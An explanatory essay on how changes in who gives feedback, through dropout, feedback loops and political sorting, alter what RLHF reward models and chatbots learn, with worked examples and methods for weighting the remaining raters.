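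Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to quit her job, and 100 raters see a blunt answer, a balanced one and a comforting one. Sixty raters rank them in that order. The other forty put the balanced answer first, the comforting one second and the blunt one last. The blunt answer gets 60% of the vote against each of the others, so its Borda count, the average of its vote shares, is 0.60. The balanced answer gets 40% against the blunt one, but everyone prefers it to the comforting one, so its count is (0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.70. The reward model ranks the balanced answer highest, even though most raters prefer the blunt one.

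If half of the forty then quit, the blunt answer's count rises to 0.75 and the balanced answer's falls to about 0.63, which puts the blunt answer first. Most raters preferred the blunt answer both before and after the dropout, so a developer who tracked only the majority's favourite would have seen no change. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. A minority can therefore keep a compromise in first place, and the compromise can lose that place when some of the minority leave.

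The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model that can assign any score to each response. Real training meets none of these assumptions, so the Borda count only approximates what a reward model learns.

Halpern and colleagues give a version that doesn't need equal chances, in which a response's Borda count is its chance of beating a response drawn at random from whatever the developer collects. This makes the ranking sensitive to near-duplicates. If the chatbot had written three slightly different comforting answers, the balanced answer would beat all of them. Its count after the dropout would then be 0.81 instead of 0.63, and it would stay ahead of the blunt answer. A change in what the system writes can therefore hide a change in the panel or be mistaken for one.

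The assumption that each response's score can be set freely also matters, because a real reward model uses the same parameters for every response, so learning to raise one score can shift others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

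The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the money. If 80% of users have high incomes, preventing dropout wouldn't be enough to protect these students, because they would be outvoted even if all of them stayed on the panel.

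The scores rank responses by their average benefit under some conditions. One condition is that the hidden differences between raters act like the same random noise on every response. The Pell Grant answer doesn't meet this condition because it matters far more to one group than to the other.

One comparison from each rater also isn't enough to tell whether raters are undecided or split into camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two from each rater can be enough to work out the mix of opinions, under fairly mild assumptions, but the developer would have to record which comparisons came from the same person.

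### How a small majority can decide nearly everything

A reward gap as small as 0.20 may have a large effect on the system's behaviour. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a case where 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. If training only maximises the reward, the ideal system always gives the response that 51% prefer.

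The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. For a choice between two responses, the system that best balances reward and penalty satisfies

odds of X over Y = (starting odds of X over Y) × exp[(r_X − r_Y)/β]

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response and β is 1, the system reproduces the raters' split exactly. In the two-group example it would write X 55% of the time before the dropout and 46% after it. With β at 0.1, another value that Xiao and colleagues tested, those figures become 88% and 17%. The panel has shifted by nine percentage points and the system by about 71.

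A lopsided starting model can have the opposite effect. If it writes X 99 times for every Y, then with β at 1 the trained system writes X 99.2% of the time before the dropout and 98.8% after it. Dropout does little harm here because the panel had little influence to begin with. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the starting model almost never gives one of the two responses, so the trained system almost never gives it, and the people who prefer that response are virtually ignored.

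The result holds even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. It assumes that the system can learn any mix of responses and that training finds the best one. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the target itself is wrong. The split is certain to match the raters' only if β is 1 and the starting model gives the responses equal probability, which Xiao and colleagues consider practically impossible for a language model.

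In a test of two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, on pairs of generated responses to the same prompts, the starting models usually gave one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. Length is the likely reason, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

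A long answer may be thousands of times less likely than a short one that expresses the same view, which weakens the evidence that people's opinions are disappearing. To find out whether a view has disappeared, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways the system might express it.

Xiao and colleagues also propose a different penalty that rewards variety. It brought the two models 29% and 41% closer to their reward models' preferences, by the measure used in the paper. A system that matched its panel perfectly would still reproduce the skew caused by dropout, writing X 46% of the time because 46% of the remaining judgments favour it.

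### Training on politically different audiences

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) report the most direct experiment on audience make-up in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained one copy of an open model on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another copy of the same model on feedback from an audience of 10% Democrats and 90% Republicans.

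The audiences were simulated. For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight candidate answers. Fifty simulated users then each marked the answer most popular with their party as better and the least popular as worse, based on how Democrats and Republicans had answered in Pew Research Center surveys. Training used DPO, so there was no separate reward model.

Törnberg and colleagues then gave both copies of each model 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply. Averaged over five runs, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions, compared with 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B.

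Two copies trained on identical audiences would also sometimes disagree, because training involves chance, and the main experiment included no such pairs for comparison. The direction of the differences is better evidence that the audience had an effect. In all five runs for each of the three models, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that leaned more Democratic on average. For any one model, the probability of this happening by chance alone is 1 in 32.

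The size of the effect depended heavily on the training settings. With a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. A developer who uses similarly cautious settings might see little effect from the same audience.

The training also affected topics that the feedback hadn't covered. Törnberg and colleagues divided the political questions into foreign policy, government and media, economics and welfare, and culture and immigration. They removed one topic at a time from training and tested the copies on the topic they had left out. The Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions, or 33.7% with differently worded instructions, and kept most of their political lean. The Mistral copies did so reliably only on economics and welfare, and the GPT-OSS copies often gave different answers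 but without a consistent political direction. Some of these tests were small, and the one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

If this happens in real training, a panel that loses members over one subject could change a model's answers on other subjects. A developer who checked only the subject that drove members away would miss those changes.

### A smaller difference between audiences

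The partisan audiences, split 90/10 and 10/90, differ by 80 percentage points, which is much more than most dropout would change a panel. In the two-group example, group A's share of the panel falls from 50% to 32%, a change of 18 points.

A second experiment by Törnberg and colleagues comes closer. They replaced part of each audience's feedback with feedback drawn from the whole survey population, so the two copies learned from increasingly similar people:

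| Feedback from the whole population | Remaining gap in the audiences' Democratic share | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 points | 3.8% |

The pair in the last row comes closest in the study to being trained on identical audiences, and it suggests that chance accounts for disagreement on about 4% of questions. The copies in the row above, which is closest to the dropout example, disagreed on 10%. After subtracting the 4% due to chance, a similar difference between audiences might change about six answers in a hundred.

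This is a rough estimate. Törnberg and colleagues ran each condition only once, on a very small model with half a billion parameters, and a second run could easily have given different figures. They also used questions on which the parties differ sharply.

In the same small model, feedback from more users made the copies less alike. The copies disagreed on 20.6% of questions with 10 simulated users per question, 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. Each audience kept its 90/10 split throughout.

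The simulated users probably exaggerate the effect because members of the same party never disagree. Every simulated Democrat prefers the answer that is most popular among Democrats, even if it has only 55% support. In the two-group example, this shortcut would make everyone in group A choose X and everyone in group B choose Y. The same dropout would then cut X's share by 18 points instead of nine.

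### Training on real people's judgments

Experiments with human raters have found smaller differences. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They then trained seven open models on each group's ratings separately.

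Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was about the same size. Models trained on women's ratings produced responses about 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's. GPT-4o-mini scored the responses and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

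These comparisons replace one group entirely with another, so losing part of a group would probably have a smaller effect. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other a good deal, unlike the simulated partisans.

Ali and colleagues found no significant spillover between qualities either. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, did not detectably change emotional awareness. This differs from the Qwen result but doesn't contradict it. People's views on taxes and immigration tend to go together, so a model can learn one from the other. There may be no such link between how people judge toxicity and how they judge emotional awareness.

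In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained Llama models on PRISM, a dataset that records who made each judgment. They used either all of its raters or a panel of 145 chosen to match US adults on seven traits, including age and religion. They compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles from a separate representative sample of Americans, and the panel's models ranked higher under all six ranking methods. However, the panel's training also gave each rater equal influence, while training on the full pool was unweighted, so some of the improvement may have come from limiting the influence of the most prolific raters.

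Those experiments all measured the behaviour of finished models. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models directly, after training them on comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The reward models then scored responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52.4% of cases. The model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so in 3.7%, and the model trained on both did so in 25.1%.

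The two halves of the data differed because the raters had different instructions, so this isn't evidence about people with different tastes. But the reward model's input didn't include those instructions, just as it usually doesn't identify the rater. If the people judging harm quit faster than the others and nobody replaced them, a larger share of new data would come from judgments of helpfulness. The reward model would then probably become easier to fool.

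### When the mix of raters hardly matters

When groups agree, losing one of them changes very little. If group A preferred X 80% of the time and group B 78%, the same three rounds of dropout would lower X's share only from 79.0% to 78.6%. Groups would often agree on questions with a clear right answer, as long as the raters know it.

Even when groups disagree, a change in the panel may not change which response scores higher. If group A preferred X 95% of the time and group B 70%, X's share would fall from 82.5% to 78% and the reward gap would shrink from 1.55 to 1.27, but X would still score much higher.

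*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing a small number of comparisons can change which language models rank highest, mainly when their scores are close. These rankings use the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models. The paper's method searches for the most influential comparisons, so it shows how fragile a ranking is, not how often ordinary dropout would change it.

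Some traits also matter more than others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares how different groups of people rank chatbots. Rankings shifted by up to 2.8 places across age groups, by 1.5 with politics and by 1.3 with ethnicity. Age was also the clearest difference between the "select" crowd workers whom Anthropic kept in 2022 and its other workers.

Ali and colleagues found that people in their fifties rated responses as less helpful than young adults did, but found no age difference in ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. A panel that lost its older members might therefore reflect what people find helpful less accurately, while its toxicity ratings stayed much the same.

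## When the model's own behaviour drives people away

In the earlier example, group A lost 30% of its members every round, whatever the model did. But people may also quit because of the model. If its answers suit group B better, members of group A leave faster. The developer then trains the next version mostly on group B's feedback, and the new answers suit group A even less.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled this loop mathematically in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and later researchers have built on their model. One of their examples is a speech recogniser that makes more errors with minority accents. Speakers who keep getting errors stop using it, so the company has fewer recordings of those accents when it trains the next version.

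### How a small imbalance grows

The model tracks the number of users in each group from one round to the next:

next size = current size × retention + newcomers

Retention is the share of a group that stays for another round. It falls as the group's loss (the average error or dissatisfaction its members experience) rises. The same number of newcomers joins each round. The developer then fits a new model that minimises the average loss across all current users, so larger groups count for more.

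Small differences in retention can greatly change a group's eventual size. If retention and the number of newcomers per round stay constant, the group's size settles at newcomers/(1 − retention). With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group settles at 10,000 users if retention is 90% and at 5,000 if it is 80%.

A fixed point is a set of group sizes that stays the same from one round to the next. It is stable if the sizes return to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows.

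Hashimoto and colleagues work through a case with one group of users at −1 and another at +1. Suppose the first group wants short answers and the second wants long ones. The model has a single setting, θ, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the user's position. The setting with the lowest average loss is the mean of the users' positions. If the groups are the same size, the mean is 0 and every user has a loss of 1.

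Retention in this case is exp(−loss), so 37% of each group stays. With 1,000 newcomers per group, there is a fixed point at 1,582 users in each group. The model serves both groups equally well at this point, but the equilibrium is unstable.

Suppose chance leaves 1,592 users who want long answers and 1,572 who want short ones. The mean moves to about 0.006, which slightly lowers the first group's loss and raises the second's. A round later the groups have 1,593 and 1,571 members. The gap has grown from 20 to 22, and it keeps growing by about 10% a round while it is small.

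Hashimoto and colleagues give a general test for this. It compares two numbers:

- **Instability measure.** This shows how strongly a change in the mix of users alters the groups' losses. Near θ = 0, raising θ changes the two groups' losses at rates of +2 and −2, and the curvature of the average loss is 2, so the measure is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4.
- **Threshold.** This is the number of groups times (1 − retention), divided by how steeply retention falls as loss rises. Here it is 2 × 0.63/0.37, or about 3.4.

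Since 4 is greater than 3.4, the equal fixed point is unstable. The model drifts towards whichever group happened to get ahead:

| Model's setting (θ) | Long-answer group that stays | Short-answer group that stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 2% |

The losing group never disappears completely because 1,000 new members still join it every round, but nearly all of them leave after one try. A company that looked only at sign-ups would see two groups of equal size.

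The result depends on how readily people leave after bad service. If retention were exp(−2 × loss), users would leave sooner, but the threshold would rise to 6.4 and a small gap would shrink. Only 14% of users would stay from one round to the next, so most would be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. This protection against a widening gap would weaken if a bad reputation also kept newcomers away.

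If the loss is absolute rather than squared distance, no retention function can make the equal fixed point stable, because the best setting is then the median, which jumps to one group's position as soon as that group has a majority. Training on preferences can come close to this when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, because a small majority can then decide nearly every answer.

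The loop should be slower with real assistants for two reasons. Developers keep old comparisons, so training doesn't depend only on current users as it does in this model. A real assistant can also give different people different answers, while θ is the same for everyone. If the assistant can predict from a request whether someone wants a short answer, it doesn't have to favour one group's preference over the other's.

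### Fairness rules that can make the loop worse

If a developer tries to stop the loop by treating groups equally, the result depends on what is made equal. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) added fairness rules to the same retention equation and studied yes-or-no decisions based on a score, such as whether to approve a loan.

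Three common rules failed to stop the loop: using the same cut-off score for both groups, approving the same share of each group, and making the rate of wrong approvals equal across the groups. Under all three, given some assumptions about the scores, a group whose share starts to shrink keeps shrinking. In simulations, even a group with more newcomers could end up as a small minority.

The rules failed because they equalised something other than what made people leave. When users left because of errors, the rule that worked gave both groups the same average loss. Each group's share of users then matched its share of newcomers.

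A chatbot developer could make the same mistake by ensuring that the model refuses as many requests from one group as from another. If people in one group leave because the refusals sound condescending, equalising the number of refusals won't make them stay.

Equalizing losses can also raise the average loss considerably. Suppose 90% of users want long answers and 10% want short ones. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.8, where it is 0.36. Equal losses require θ = 0, which raises the average to 1. The minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 1, but the majority's rises from 0.04 to 1.

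### Training for the people a model serves worst

Equalising losses requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and many companies don't have this information. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method that works without it, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

The developer first chooses the size of the smallest group to protect, such as 20% of users. Training then minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of the data, within a limit that depends on that size. This worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up 20% or more of users. Lowering it therefore limits how badly the model can serve any such group, even one the developer hasn't identified.

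In practice, DRO sets a cut-off, ignores every example with a loss below it, and minimises the sum of the squared amounts by which the other losses exceed it. Suppose nine users have a loss of 0.2, a tenth has a loss of 1.0, and the cut-off is 0.5. A change to the model would raise the nine users' losses to 0.3 and lower the tenth user's to 0.7. Ordinary training would reject this change because the average loss rises from 0.28 to 0.34. DRO would accept it because the only excess over the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

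Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. With ordinary training, one group's accuracy usually collapsed after about 300 rounds, but with distributionally robust optimization (DRO) it stayed at about 80%.

They also tested the method with people, using simple autocomplete systems trained on tweets. The share of tweets in African-American English ranged from 10% to 90%, and for each mix they trained one system normally and another with DRO. They then asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to retype ten tweets each using one of the systems, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it.

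For tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. If retention stayed at those levels, the minority group would eventually be twice as large with DRO as without it.

But the workers answered a hypothetical question once, and Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds from their answers. The researchers also assigned the tweets, so some workers may have typed in a dialect they don't use. The experiment is fair evidence that DRO can improve a product for a minority, but the researchers didn't observe anyone leaving.

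The main objection to DRO is that it gives extra weight to whatever the model predicts badly, which can be careless or malicious data rather than data from a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist sabotage.

The problem would be especially serious for a reward model. Suppose 90% of raters choose response X over response Y. Ordinary training gives X a score 2.2 higher than Y's, with a loss of 0.11 on each comparison X won and 2.3 on each one Y won. The votes for Y could come from people who sincerely prefer it or from people trying to spoil the data. In either case, DRO set to protect a group as small as 10% would give X and Y equal scores.

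Hidden repeats would help to identify people who click at random, but a saboteur who reverses every choice would pass.

### Leaving one assistant for another

In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, people who leave disappear, but a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can switch to Claude or Gemini. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 170 users for *Beyond Benchmarks* and found that 82% had used two or more assistants in the previous six months. They recruited mainly through technology forums, so the figure for the general public may be lower.

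Users leaving a service can be an improvement when services compete. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) analysed several services that each retrain on their own users, while users move towards whichever service suits them best. They proved that an outcome is stable, meaning the system returns to it after any small disturbance, only if each group of users uses a single service.

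In the example of short and long answers, one service could settle at −1 and another at +1. Everyone's loss would then be zero, compared with 1 under a single compromise. Each panel would have lost an entire group, but no one would be worse off. This requires a company willing to serve each group, and the services can also settle into a worse arrangement.

People who sort themselves by politics may be more satisfied but lose a common source of facts. Törnberg and colleagues showed in fine-tuning experiments that partisan audiences can make copies of a model diverge. They also simulated what happens when people then choose between the changed models.

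Their simulation has 5,000 users and four AI models. Each user has a fixed political position between −1 (left) and +1 (right), and most are near −0.4 or +0.4. The AI models start close to 0. In each round, every user picks one, with a probability proportional to

exp(−α × distance between user and model + ρ if the user chose it last time)

Here α measures how much users care about political fit, and ρ measures habit. Each AI model then moves according to its audience:

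new position = old position + η × (average feedback − old position) − λ × old position

The parameter η is how strongly the AI model responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly it is pulled back towards neutral. In the main simulation, α = 4, η = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.

Suppose a user at +0.4 can choose between only two models, one at −0.1 and one at +0.1. The user picks the nearer one 69% of the time. If feedback from the +0.1 model's audience averages +0.2, that model moves to +0.104. This tiny step makes the model slightly more attractive to users on the right, who then supply more of its feedback.

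Over 100 rounds, small random differences between the AI models grew into lasting political differences. The models generally kept their left-right order, with a correlation of 0.97 between starting and final positions. The differences largely stopped growing when Törnberg and colleagues shuffled the feedback between models or gave every model the same pooled feedback, while habit made the models drift further apart.

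#### How much do users care about political fit?

Törnberg and colleagues drew on a separate experiment with 1,884 Americans to choose values for α and ρ. Participants judged the output of four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in the paid one. About 71% of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, though this could reflect a lasting opinion of its quality as well as habit.

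A simplified version of the simulation, with users only at −0.4 and +0.4, shows why the value of α matters so much. The audience of a model at a small distance z from neutral has an average position of about 0.4 × α × z. The model moves further out only if

0.4 × α > 1 + λ/η

With the main settings, AI models drift apart only if α is greater than 3. The 20-point gap implies an α of about 4 if participants saw one system as 0.1 closer to them than the other, but only about 2 if they saw it as 0.2 closer. Nobody measured this perceived difference, so the experiment is compatible both with models drifting apart and with models staying together, as Törnberg and colleagues' own simulations also show.

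The main simulation uses a value near the top of the plausible range, and its AI models respond about as strongly as those in the more intensive fine-tuning runs. If they instead respond as strongly as the models in the cautious runs, the simplified threshold rises to about 3.9.

Other evidence confirms that users sort themselves by politics. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1.67 million fact-check requests that users of the social network X sent to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. People asking Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity.

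Sorting can be stronger when the political difference is obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. The left-leaning one attracted 89% of liberals, 75% of moderates and 36% of conservatives.

These studies show that people choose between systems that already differ. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether users notice and respond to the differences that feedback produces. The feedback loop depends on users responding to those differences.

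### When people adapt to the model and stay

People may also get used to a model that doesn't suit them. If someone who once preferred short answers comes to expect long ones, the panel's preferences change without anyone leaving. This resembles panel conditioning, except that the model's outputs cause the change.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this process. In each round, users see several outputs and choose one, and they are more likely to choose an output that matches their current preferences. The developer trains the next model on the chosen outputs. The users' preferences then move a little towards the new model's average output.

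If the training data contains only outputs that users chose, a small early advantage can grow until one kind of output takes over. If it also contains enough outside data, the system reaches the same outcome wherever it starts.

Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator that initially produced ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers. When simulated users started with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users preferred cats, cats came to dominate. All ten kinds remained about equally common when 90% of each training batch came from a balanced set of real photographs.

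The experiment shows the effect of repeated selection more clearly than the effect of users changing their preferences. The simulated users started with a strong preference, which moved only 1% of the way towards the model's average each round. Changing that rate made little difference to the outcome. No real people took part, so the results also can't show how quickly exposure to a chatbot changes what people want from it.

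It is also unclear how much outside data is needed. With the main experiment's settings, the proof guarantees a single outcome only if user-chosen material makes up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The proof assumes the worst case at every step, and much more user-chosen material worked in practice. In one test, user-chosen material made up two-thirds of the data, and the remaining third, carefully chosen outside data, was enough to keep each of four rarer kinds of picture above 8%. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) likewise finds that a fairly small amount of real data can stabilise repeated training of language models.

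Changes in panel members' preferences would be harder to notice than dropout, because attendance could remain perfect and satisfaction could rise while members moved away from what they originally wanted. Persuading people to stay would not stop this, so it may need a different remedy.

### Which raters leave because of the model?

The loop fits product users best, because they have to use the answers they get, and many of them do leave. *State of AI* (2026) examines usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and finds that even the most loyal groups of new users had shrunk to about 40% of their original size by the fifth month. But these figures count people who stopped using a particular model, and some may have moved to a newer one from the same company.

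Bad answers don't always drive people away, so a model of attrition that assumes retention always falls as errors rise is too simple. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 10,000 messages from 36 undergraduates. Students who showed frustration or repeatedly had to clarify their requests were more likely to stop using ChatGPT. But the strongest predictor of increased use the following week was an apology from ChatGPT, which usually follows a mistake. Mistakes that ChatGPT acknowledges and corrects may do little harm to retention, or persistent students may receive more apologies because they use it more.

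Some unhappy users complain instead of leaving. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many people campaigned to bring it back, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that users described its replacement as less creative and less nuanced. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o mentioned the lack of an equivalent alternative. People without a better alternative may stay and keep giving feedback, which would weaken the loop, but neither study measured how many users left.

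Other departures have little to do with quality. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who stopped using the companion app Character.AI. Some blamed filters, bugs or the removal of favourite characters, while others had started spending more time with friends or a partner. If many users leave because they have more company, those who remain may be lonelier on average, even if the app serves everyone equally well.

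The loop applies much less to contractors, because they mostly leave over pay, distress or cancelled projects, and reading bad answers is part of their job.

A developer could still create a similar loop by dismissing raters. Suppose it removes those who often disagree with an AI judge, then trains the next judge on the remaining raters' choices. A rater's chance of staying would depend on agreement with the current system, much as a user's does in Hashimoto and colleagues' equation. Each judge would therefore affect whose choices are used to train the next one.

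## Weighting the people who remain

When part of a panel has left, the developer can weight the remaining members' judgments differently so that the group matches the target population. Pollsters do this routinely. Machine-learning researchers "typically don't", according to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026).

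*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) argues that developers should weight labellers' judgments. Bias arises when the same traits affect both whether people take on labelling work and which labels they give. A cyclist who hates cars parked in bike lanes may be more willing than most to label photos of possible violations, and more likely to label them as violations. Developers could recruit a wider range of people, but many have no interest in the work. They could also train labellers to judge more alike, but on a preference panel this would remove the differences of opinion the panel is meant to record. Weighting leaves the judgments unchanged and adjusts only how much each one counts.

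### Calculating the weights

The simplest method is post-stratification. The developer divides people into groups and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the panel

In the two-group example, A and B each make up half the population, but after three rounds of dropout A is only 32% of the panel. Members of A therefore get a weight of 0.5/0.32, or about 1.56, and members of B get 0.5/0.68, or about 0.74. With these weights, each group counts as 268 people. Since A chooses response X 80% of the time and B chooses it 30% of the time, weighting raises X's share from 46% back to 55%, and the reward model again scores X higher.

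With several traits, post-stratification needs a population figure for every combination. Three traits with four categories each make 64 combinations, so a panel of 145 would have about two people in each, and probably nobody in some. Raking avoids this by matching one trait at a time. Suppose half the population is young and half is female, but a panel of 100 has too many young people and too many women:

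| | Young women | Young men | Older women | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| After matching age | 28.6 | 21.4 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| After matching sex | 23.1 | 28.1 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Matching on sex slightly throws off the match on age, with young people now making up 51.2% of the total. The developer adjusts for age again, which leaves women at 50.1%, and keeps alternating until both traits fit. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait. But it doesn't match combinations of traits, so if older men have unusual tastes, the panel may still give them too much or too little influence.

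Inverse probability weighting uses the panel's own records instead of population figures. The developer uses what was known before anyone left to estimate each person's chance of staying, then weights each person who stayed by one divided by that chance. Someone with a 25% chance of staying gets a weight of four, and stands for herself and three similar people who left. In the two-group example, the weights are 1/0.343 for A and 1/0.729 for B, or about 2.92 and 1.37. These have the same ratio as the post-stratification weights, so the answer is again 55%.

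Weighting the remaining members restores the panel's original makeup. If that panel was unlike the public, the developer has to correct for that as well.

### Putting the weights into training

The standard Bradley–Terry loss has one term for each comparison. To weight it, the developer multiplies each term by the weight w_i of the rater i who made the judgment. A further division by N_i, the number of comparisons that rater supplied, stops prolific raters from dominating:

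loss = −Σ_i (w_i/N_i) Σ_j log[1/(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

The inner sum covers all of one rater's comparisons, and the outer sum covers all raters. In the earlier panel of ten, short answers got 53% of the votes because the one rater who preferred them rated so often. Dividing by N_i and weighting raters equally reduces that share to 10%, which matches the proportion of raters who prefer short answers. But a single hurried click from someone who rated once then counts as much as a hundred judgments from someone else, so a developer might want to require a minimum number of comparisons per rater.

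Sana and colleagues used DPO to train language models with this kind of weighting. They set each rater's weight to the rater's chance of being picked in a hypothetical lottery for panels of 145 people resembling US adults. An AI judge preferred the largest model trained this way over the one trained on unweighted data in 52.0% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the gain is small but probably real. Training on just one of the panels, with a tenth of the training comparisons, gave a much higher win rate of 61.8%.

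This is puzzling, because Sana and colleagues also prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could pick. Perhaps the one panel they drew was lucky. Training may also have affected the result. Every model got the same number of updates, so each of the small panel's comparisons was used about twenty times and each of the full dataset's about twice. However, retraining the panel's model with fewer updates didn't change the models' ranking. Sana and colleagues take the results as support for making panels representative when collecting preferences, but they picked their panel from existing data, so the experiment doesn't compare better recruitment with weighting.

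Other recent methods weight responses or data sources instead of people. *CausalRM* reweights training examples by the estimated chance that a user gives feedback on a response. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights preference data from mixed sources to train specialised reward models. Neither approach by itself makes the raters representative of a population.

A developer also has to apply the weights to individual votes, before reducing them to a majority label. Projects often collect about three judgments per item, and Eckman and colleagues point out that three people can't represent a population. In the shrunken two-group panel, all three raters would come from B on 31% of comparisons, leaving no A vote to count more heavily. Weighting can still work across many similar comparisons if the developer keeps the separate votes.

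Old comparisons need their own weights, because the panel that made them had a different mix of members.

### When the remaining members differ from those who left

All these methods use a group's remaining members to represent those who left. Suppose the members of group A who most favoured X have gone, and the rest choose it only 60% of the time. Without weights, X gets about 40% of the panel's judgments. With the same weights as before, it gets 45%, which is closer to the true 55% but still below half. The panel would appear to the developer to match the population perfectly, but the reward model would prefer Y.

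Earlier judgments can sometimes correct the estimate. Suppose 400 of the original 500 A members always choose X and 100 always choose Y, and that 103 of the first group and 69 of the second remain. If the developer kept their first-round choices, it can estimate each group's chance of staying, which is 26% for the first and 69% for the second. The weights are then about 3.88 and 1.45, which restore the groups to 400 and 100 and the overall share for X to 55%. But if people left because they had changed their minds since their last recorded judgment, their answers are missing not at random, and no weight based on the records will correct the estimate.

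Morandi and Viswanathan give some idea of how large the remaining error could be. In their simulation of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, they applied inverse probability weights by topic:

| How often dissatisfied users click, compared with satisfied ones | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Up to 3 times as often | 18 points | 12 points |
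| Up to 10 times as often | 36 points | 25 points |
| Up to 30 times as often | 43 points | 31 points |

(The paper's abstract gives the smallest unweighted error as 25 points, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.)

Weighting by topic nearly removed the error when only the topic affected clicking, but left most of it when satisfaction also had an effect. Morandi and Viswanathan then added rough assumptions about how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied users do. This cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. The error was near the top of that range, at 12.5 points, when satisfaction did not affect clicking, because the method still assumed that it did.

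They say that a company can read the necessary facts off its feedback dashboard. I doubt that this is enough.

A dashboard shows how many complaints arrive but not how many dissatisfied users said nothing, so the company would have to find that out another way.

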